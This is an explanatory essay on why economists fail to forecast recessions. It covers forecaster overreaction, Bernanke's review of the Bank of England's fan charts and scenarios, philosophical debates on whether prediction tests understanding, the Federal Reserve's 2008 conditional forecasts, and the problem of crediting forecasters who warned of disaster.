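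Individuals can overreact while their average moves too slowly. Suppose growth is going to be 2 points lower than everyone expects. Four forecasters each have some unreliable evidence of their own, which points to changes of −6, −3, −1 and +2 points. Because the evidence is poor, each should move only a quarter of the way towards it. They overrate it and move halfway:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C | Forecaster D | Average |
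|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own evidence | −6 | −3 | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| Justified revision | −1.5 | −0.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Actual revision | −3 | −1.5 | −0.5 | +1 | −1 |

Each forecaster revises twice as much as they should, but the average forecast at first moves only half the distance. It moves the rest of the way as forecasters learn what the others know. If they had been less sure of themselves, the average would have moved even more slowly, so a slow-moving average is weak evidence that any forecaster is being stubborn.

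Forecasters may also be afraid of being wrong alone. If a lone false alarm hurts a forecaster twice as much as a lone correct warning helps, the forecaster benefits from predicting a recession only when its probability is above two-thirds. There is little direct evidence for this fear. Forecasters also miss booms, which counts against it, as does their overprecision in the Philadelphia Fed's survey, which publishes individual answers without names. New York Fed forecasts were very close to the private consensus before the crisis, but there is a more innocent explanation than fear. As Potter notes, the average forecast has been at least as accurate over long periods as any individual's, so it is sensible to stay near it.

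Late and revised data, like the early GDP figures for 2008, are the best-documented reason forecasters are slow to cut their forecasts. But such data cannot fully explain why one forecast revision predicts the next, because forecasters who know that bad news is arriving late can allow for it by making a larger first cut.

Some delay comes from how institutions work. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that the Bank's staff usually started from the previous quarter's forecast and made small changes. When a model went wrong, they often corrected its results by judgement without changing the model. He warned that these habits could hide a real change in the economy for some time.

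### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank had asked Bernanke in 2023 to review its forecasting, after inflation rose far more than it had predicted. He found that its forecasts had become much less accurate, but so had those of six other central banks and of other British forecasters. He thought the main reason was a series of global shocks that nobody could easily have foreseen, including the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

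Bernanke was more critical of how the Bank described its uncertainty. For about three decades it had published fan charts, in which shaded bands around the most likely path of inflation or growth showed how probable other outcomes were. The Bank based the width of the bands on its forecast errors since 2004, but gave less weight to those of 2020. Its Monetary Policy Committee, the nine people who set interest rates, could then widen, narrow or tilt the fan. Bernanke sat in on the committee's meetings and concluded that these adjustments had little basis in data and gave "a false sense of precision". The charts for different variables could also be inconsistent with one another, and the public paid them little attention. He recommended dropping the charts.

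Like the Great Moderation, the errors of 2020 raise the question of how well an unusual period predicts future errors. Including them makes the ranges too wide if pandemics and similar disasters are one-off events, but leaving them out makes the ranges too narrow if something of that size happens every decade or so.

Bernanke wanted the Bank to replace the charts with its record of past errors, a discussion of the main risks, and a few alternative scenarios. A scenario is a conditional forecast, such as what would happen to inflation if energy prices were 20 per cent higher. He argued that scenarios would show more clearly how much a forecast depends on its assumptions. In November 2022, the Bank published a forecast of a long recession. It was based on the interest rates investors expected, which were probably higher than the committee itself expected. Another gloomy forecast, three months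 earlier, was based on the assumption that the government would do nothing more about household energy bills, although almost everyone thought it would. A second scenario with more realistic assumptions would have shown readers how much of the gloom was due to the original ones.

Scenarios can also help explain past mistakes. Suppose the Bank predicted inflation of 3 per cent and it turned out to be 9. If staff rerun the forecast with the energy prices that actually occurred and get 7 per cent, energy accounts for 4 percentage points of the error. The other 2 come from something else, such as a faulty model or bad judgement.

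But a scenario with no probability attached cannot be checked for calibration. If the Bank says that inflation will be 5 per cent if energy prices rise, and they do not rise, nobody can tell whether it was right. Outsiders could check the fan charts, for example by comparing how often inflation ended up inside the bands with how often the Bank had said it would. Publishing past errors, as Bernanke suggested, would preserve some of that accountability.

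The Bank promised in April 2024 to act on all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations, and it has since changed how it communicates, including its use of scenarios. Central Banking's *Scenario analysis difficult to get right, say BoE watchers* reports that economists at a private debate welcomed the attempt to convey uncertainty but warned that scenarios could confuse the Bank's message. Another economist had argued earlier, in *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of responses edited by Aikman and Barwell, that tying guidance on interest rates to scenarios might make investors demand a higher return on British assets.

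Aikman and Barwell (2026) also report extensive discussion of questions the review left open, including whether the committee should publish its preferred path for interest rates. Bernanke had considered having the Bank forecast its own rate but thought the change too large to recommend without further debate. That change would address the problem of November 2022, because the main forecast would then be based on the interest rates the committee expected to set.

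## Whether failing to forecast means failing to understand

Forecasters have missed nearly all recessions a year ahead. This shows that economists do not know why recessions happen only if people who understand something can predict it. Some philosophers and economists have defended that assumption, while others point out that seismologists understand earthquakes but cannot say when the next one will come. Bernanke and others take a middle position, that economists should be able to predict how much damage a crisis will do, even if not when it will start.

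### Prediction as the test of a theory

The philosopher Carl Hempel gave the best-known argument for linking explanation to prediction. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), he and Paul Oppenheim held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the conditions that came before it. Suppose it were a law that employment falls whenever indebted households lose a fifth of their housing wealth and the central bank cannot offset the loss. An economist could use the same argument from this law to predict the 2008 recession beforehand or explain it afterward. On Hempel's view, anyone who can really explain a recession could have predicted it from the same information.

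An economist may know the right law and still miss a recession because she does not know that house prices are about to fall. Hempel's standard requires her to predict the recession only "from the same information" that explains it, which here includes the fall in house prices. That is much easier than saying whether output will fall next year.

Other philosophers found cases where people seem able to explain an event they could not have predicted. Michael Scriven pointed to paresis, a brain disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop, though most of them never do. Doctors can explain a patient's paresis by the earlier infection, but they would have predicted that the patient would not develop the disease. Hempel replied that such explanations are incomplete. Credit booms may similarly help explain financial crises even when the odds were against one. In the data that Greenwood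 and his co-authors studied, a crisis followed a boom within three years about 40 per cent of the time.

A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it, and Hempel came to doubt that every sound prediction is also an explanation. The yield curve may similarly predict recessions without explaining them.

In his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by whether its predictions come true, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. For him, predictions included both forecasts and claims about the past that nobody had yet checked. Mian and Sufi's household-debt theory implied that shops would lose more jobs in high-debt counties and that factories would not, and census figures matched both predictions. By Friedman's standard the theory passed a test, although it did not predict when the recession would happen.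 Such tests are weaker when economists already have a good idea of what the figures will show, which is hard to rule out in studies of the past.

Noah Smith makes the bluntest case against economists. His Noahpinion post *We don't know why recessions or inflations happen* (2014) compares macroeconomics with fusion power, another problem that very clever people have failed to solve for decades. In *Macro, what have you done for me lately?* (2012), he wrote that "there's no obvious reason why recessions shouldn't be predictable in advance". He also doubted that economists knew much more about the shocks behind recessions than they had in 1972.

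Some leading economists have given him support. Robert Lucas once believed that all depressions were mainly monetary. *Doctors without diagnoses* (Roberts, 2014), citing a column by Smith, reports that by 2012 Lucas thought real shocks had caused most of the post-war recessions before 2007, and that financial shocks had mattered in the 1930s and after 2008. Another famous macroeconomist, asked over dinner by a columnist in The Japan Times what really causes recessions, answered, "Unexplained shocks to investment."

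Smith blames a shortage of data, because recessions are rare and similar ones are rarer still. Roberts, a Marxist economist, replies that there are plenty of data and that mainstream economists have the wrong theories. He cites a study of 251 quarters of US figures in which profits started to fall long before investment did and could account for 44 per cent of its movements. He takes this as evidence that falling profits cause slumps. But falling profits may predict slumps without causing them. Profits would also fall first if customers began to cut back or interest rates rose, and either could reduce investment too.

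Smith's readers persuaded him that he had overstated his case on one point. Costas Alexandrakis reminded him that research on expectations had discredited the idea that governments could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Economists learned what this policy would do without knowing what would cause the next recession.

Judging a theory by its predictions does keep it from surviving every outcome. Steve Hanke and John Greenwood, who base their forecasts on the quantity of money, predicted a recession for 2023. When none came, Hanke explained that the excess money in the economy was running out more slowly than they had assumed. "So, we changed our forecast, but not our model," he wrote in a reply included in *Whassup with those economists who predicted a recession that then didn't happen?* (2024). They now expected the recession in late 2024, but it did not come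 then either. Keeping a model after one miss is reasonable, but if its users can postpone the predicted date indefinitely, no outcome will count against it.

### Understanding without dates

Seismologists know that earthquakes happen when strain builds up in the Earth's crust and a fault gives way. They can say which regions are dangerous, but not in which week an earthquake will happen. Courts and newspapers do not always accept this. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) compares the case with how people judged economists after 2008.

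Seismology shows that it is possible to understand an event without being able to predict when it will happen, but it does not show that economists understand recessions. People believe seismologists because other evidence supports them, such as measurements of the strain along a fault and of how waves travel through rock. Economists still disagree about what went wrong in 2008, with some blaming household debt and others short-term funding. The comparison with seismology would be stronger if they agreed on the cause.

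Hendry and Mizon (2012) argue more generally in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models* that sound policy advice requires understanding how the economy works, but accurate forecasting may not. People can also watch only a limited number of dangers. The Big Questions' *A Little Perspective* (2014) argues that economists missed the financial crisis, as most doctors missed the 2014 Ebola epidemic, because they were reasonably paying attention to something else.

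Lucas offered a reason why economists could not predict when a financial crisis would happen even if they understood it perfectly. *In defence of the dismal science* (Lucas, 2009) starts from the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that share prices already reflect all relevant, generally available information. If a reliable formula showed that share prices would fall by 30 per cent next Friday, investors would sell today to avoid the loss, so prices would fall today and the formula would be wrong about Friday. The economist John Kay accepts this argument, though he is scathing about the rest of Lucas's defence. Nobody could have had good grounds for announcing that Lehman would fail on 15 September, because people would have acted on the news and Lehman would have failed at once.

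The argument works only for sudden events predicted for a specific date. An article on Mises Wire, a free-market site, points out that people can see a situation is unsustainable without knowing when it will end. If economists announced a 40 per cent chance of a crisis within three years, share prices would probably drop a little, but the crisis could still come and the forecast could still be right. Recessions are also slower than crashes. A company that expects poor sales next year may stop hiring now, but companies cannot make the whole recession happen immediately.

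Smith gives further replies in Noahpinion's *Weak defenses of the Lucas/Prescott Program* (2012). A financial crisis involves more than a fall in prices, so six months' notice would help a government prepare even if share prices fell immediately. An economist could also predict that a collapse will happen unless the government takes a certain step. Investors do not know whether it will take that step, so prices need not fully reflect the warning. And markets may not be efficient. Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier have described a market in which everybody knows that a crash is coming but cannot profit from knowing it.

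A warning can also prove false because people act on it. In 2009 American regulators tested whether large banks had enough capital to keep lending through a longer and deeper recession than most forecasters expected. As Potter explains, the idea was that such a recession would be less likely if the banks were strong enough to get through it.

This could distort the forecasting record badly. Suppose ten recessions threaten, economists foresee seven of them, and the central bank prevents all seven. The record will then show three unforeseen recessions and seven false alarms. A reader of Smith's blog similarly concluded from Scott Sumner's views that if the Federal Reserve can prevent any recession it sees coming, the only ones left will be those that nobody predicted.

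Heeded warnings probably don't explain most of the misses, though. Forecasters in the study of 63 countries hardly ever predicted a recession a year ahead, whether or not one followed, so governments had few public warnings to act on. Some forecasters may have seen a recession coming but predicted growth because they expected the government to prevent it. But then they were wrong about what the government would do, or about whether it would work.

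### Predicting the damage

Bernanke separates two failures that critics often treat as one. Economists did not foresee the financial crisis, and once it began they underestimated what it would do to output and jobs. He calls the first a failure of economic engineering. When a bridge collapses, engineers should improve how they design and inspect bridges, but they don't need to rethink basic physics. Bank panics have happened for centuries, and policymakers in 2008 still drew on what Walter Bagehot wrote about them in the nineteenth century. Economists had failed to see that an old-fashioned panic could happen in a new and complicated financial system.

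He thinks the second failure is more serious and says it seems to implicate "basic macroeconomics". Bernanke knew from history that long, deep recessions often follow financial crises. But he had few usable estimates of how deep this one might be, and forecasts from the models that should have supplied them were far too optimistic.

*Monetary Policy during the Financial Crisis* (Kohn and Sack, 2018) describes how far the Federal Reserve's forecasts fell short. In August 2008, Fed staff devised a "severe financial stress" scenario that was meant to be much worse than they expected. Financial conditions deteriorated sharply and investors doubted the solvency of many institutions, but unemployment rose only to 6.7 per cent, 0.2 points higher than in the staff's scenario for a typical recession. The table compares this with other forecasts from the period. The December figure comes from Equitable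 Growth's *Yes, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein Were Far on the Pessimistic (and Correct) Side*.

| Date | Forecast or scenario | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | Staff forecast for the end of 2009 | Just over 5.5% |
| August 2008 | Staff scenario: typical recession | 6.5% |
| August 2008 | Staff scenario: severe financial stress | 6.7% |
| October 2008 | Rate-setters' forecasts for late 2009 | Just over 7% |
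| December 2008 | Staff forecast of the peak | 8.2% |
| March 2009 | Staff forecast of the peak | 9.5% |
| October 2009 | Actual peak | 10% |

The August scenario is an imperfect test of whether the staff understood the economy. A conditional forecast fails only if its condition comes true, and the stress that followed was worse than they had described. Part of the error was therefore a failure to imagine stress that severe. The October and December forecasts are harder to excuse, because Lehman had already collapsed. The December forecast also appears to have assumed a much smaller government stimulus than Congress later passed. With the larger stimulus, it would have been even further below the actual peak.

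Lucas judged the models less harshly. He wrote that those used in 2007 by Frederic Mishkin, then a Federal Reserve governor, had shown only what would happen without a crisis, which is a fair defence. He also wrote that similar models, given new information after Lehman's failure, produced very accurate estimates of how far private spending would fall over the next two quarters. This second claim is hard to reconcile with the table, or with Kohn and Sack's account of March 2009, when officials found the economy declining even faster than they had recently expected.

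Bob Tetlow's experiment, which came up in the dispute between Bernanke and Krugman, is a cleaner test because it uses the financial shocks that actually occurred. Tetlow took the Federal Reserve's forecast from December 2006 and added the later shocks to seven financial variables in its model, including share prices, mortgage rates and the yields on risky corporate bonds. Unemployment in the model rose by more than 2 percentage points, while actual unemployment rose by about 5. Kohn and Sack think the model left out much of what happens when lending breaks down. The effects of shocks in the model were also proportional to their size, because economists had fitted it to calmer times.

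Even this result does not show that finance was the missing factor. Kohn and Sack acknowledge that the model also registered weak demand and lower productivity, and that economists disagree about whether the financial crisis caused these too.

Some economists avoided this mistake. In October 2008 the economic historian Barry Eichengreen told the journalist Justin Fox that he doubted the United States could avoid double-digit unemployment, but thought it could avoid the 24 per cent of 1933. He relied mostly on history and judgement. The same month Casey Mulligan, quoted in Econbrowser's *Famous Conditional Forecasts from the Real Business Cycle Side*, predicted that employment would not drop below 134 million, "barring a nuclear war or other violent national disaster". Payroll employment fell below 130 million. Both men knew that a crisis was under way, so their forecasts differed more because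 of how they thought the economy worked than because of lucky timing. Still, these are only two forecasts, and Smith acknowledges that Eichengreen may have been lucky.

When Potter published his review of the New York Fed's mistakes, the economist David Andolfatto objected in the comments to criticizing economists for missing the recession. He wrote that they can say only that there will be crises, and can offer conditional forecasts of what would follow one. He added that everyone knows Vesuvius will one day erupt over Naples, and that when it does, people will complain that the authorities failed to predict it.

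Potter agreed that the exact timing of a recession is hard to predict, but he did not accept that economists had done well at conditional forecasts. Very few economists at government agencies and large banks had predicted how deep the recession would be, even assuming there would be one. He thought Andolfatto avoided this problem by talking about a crisis instead of a recession.

The choice of condition greatly changes the forecast. The two American recessions before 2007 were mild, so an economist who assumed only that a recession was coming had good reason to expect another mild one, while one who assumed a severe banking crisis should have expected something much worse. Andolfatto's defence therefore works only if economists would have forecast the damage correctly once they knew there was a crisis, and most of the Federal Reserve's forecasts suggest they would not have.

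### How much each failure should count

A failed conditional forecast is stronger evidence that economists do not understand recessions than a missed date is. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that economists do and do not understand recessions. Suppose also, with invented figures, that economists would miss the date 90 per cent of the time if they understood recessions and 97 per cent of the time if they did not. In 100 attempts under each condition, there would be 187 misses, 97 of them by economists who do not understand recessions. A miss would therefore raise that person's estimate of the chance that economists do not understand recessions from 50 to only 52 per cent.

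A conditional forecast should be easier for economists who understand the economy. Suppose that they fail in 20 of 100 attempts, while economists who lack that understanding fail in 70 of 100. The second group would then account for 70 of the 90 failures.

| Result | Probability if economists understand | Probability if they do not | Belief that they do not understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| They miss the date | 0.90 | 0.97 | 52% |
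| They get the date right | 0.10 | 0.03 | 23% |
| They fail a conditional forecast | 0.2 | 0.7 | 78% |
| They pass a conditional forecast | 0.8 | 0.3 | 27% |

Hardly anyone can predict the date of a recession, so missing it is weak evidence that economists do not understand recessions, though getting it right would be impressive. Ten independent misses would together raise the probability that economists do not understand to 68 per cent. But real misses are far from independent, since forecasters in dozens of countries missed the same global collapse.

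The 78 per cent figure depends on how often good economists would fail a conditional forecast. If new shocks often arrive after the forecast, good economists might fail half the time, and one failure would then raise the belief to only 58 per cent. So it matters whether the August 2008 scenario described the right conditions. Large errors can also be normal for a difficult subject. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, found that the Bank of England's inflation forecasts were still accurate by common benchmarks, despite large recent errors.

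The example also leaves no room for partial understanding. Economists in 2008 knew that panics were dangerous and roughly how to stop one, but their models could not show how many jobs a panic would destroy. An economist could even make an accurate conditional forecast without knowing the mechanism. Eichengreen's prediction of double-digit unemployment would have been just as good whether past crises did their damage through banks or through household debt.

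### What a correct warning shows

Some people did warn of trouble. The Economist's *What went wrong with economics* (2009) names Robert Shiller of Yale, Nouriel Roubini of New York University and a team at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. Potter grants that Roubini judged the risk of a very bad outcome much better than the New York Fed or most professional forecasters did. If missing the recession counts against most economists, these few should presumably get credit for predicting it, though how much depends on how often they had warned before.

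Lerch and colleagues show the problem with judging forecasters only after a disaster. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each made up of a part that a good forecaster could know in advance and a larger part that nobody could. One forecaster reports the knowable part, a second always predicts the average, and a third reports the knowable part plus a large exaggeration. The table gives their average squared errors, where lower is better.

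| Forecaster | All outcomes | The most extreme 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Reports what is knowable | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Always exaggerates | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The forecaster who exaggerates does by far the worst overall but the best on extreme outcomes, the only ones newspapers are likely to look back on. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that this gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate, because nobody checks their predictions when the disaster does not happen. Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. For Roubini, that would mean looking at every year he predicted a recession, not only 2008.

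*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, 2010) uses forecasts from about 50 economists in The Wall Street Journal's survey, made from July 2002 to July 2005. It reports that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. The forecaster who correctly predicted the largest number of extreme events had by far the worst overall record, Denrell said in an interview reproduced in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2020). One economist, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation after a maker of $250 jeans told him he could not keep up with demand. In the two previous periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*.

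Fang argues in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that people who weigh all the evidence rarely predict extreme events, while people who overreact to a single clue often do. Suppose 80 careful forecasters each have a 10 per cent chance of predicting a crash in the year it happens, and 20 reckless ones predict a crash every other year whatever the evidence. When the crash comes, about eight careful forecasters and ten reckless ones will have predicted it, so most of those who were right will have ignored the evidence.

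The study covers only three years of ordinary movements in inflation and interest rates, so it cannot show that those who warned before 2008 were reckless. But some of them had warned too early. Barkley Rosser, an economist who also called the housing bubble, wrote in a comment on Noahpinion that Roubini and Dean Baker had forecast a recession for 2007, about a year too soon. He was harsher about the investor Peter Schiff, who he said had been predicting doom for eight years, along with a massive inflation that never came.

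Being early is not always a serious fault. Scientific American quotes the economist Paul Samuelson's 1966 joke, usually told to mock the stock market, that Wall Street had predicted nine of the last five recessions. An indicator that caught all five recessions and was right five times out of nine would be much better than the year-ahead forecasts in the 63-country study, which missed nearly every recession and gave more false alarms than correct warnings.

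The reasons behind a warning are often easier to test than the warning itself. Rosser says he disagreed with Baker and Roubini in late 2006 because he thought a weaker dollar would raise exports and delay the recession. Exports did rise, and the economy kept growing through most of 2007. In July 2008 he warned that a crash was coming soon. By his own account, he was right about the delay and one of the reasons for it, which is better evidence of understanding than a correct date alone. Someone who predicted a crash every year would also have been right in 2008, but could not have explained why it did not come in 2007.
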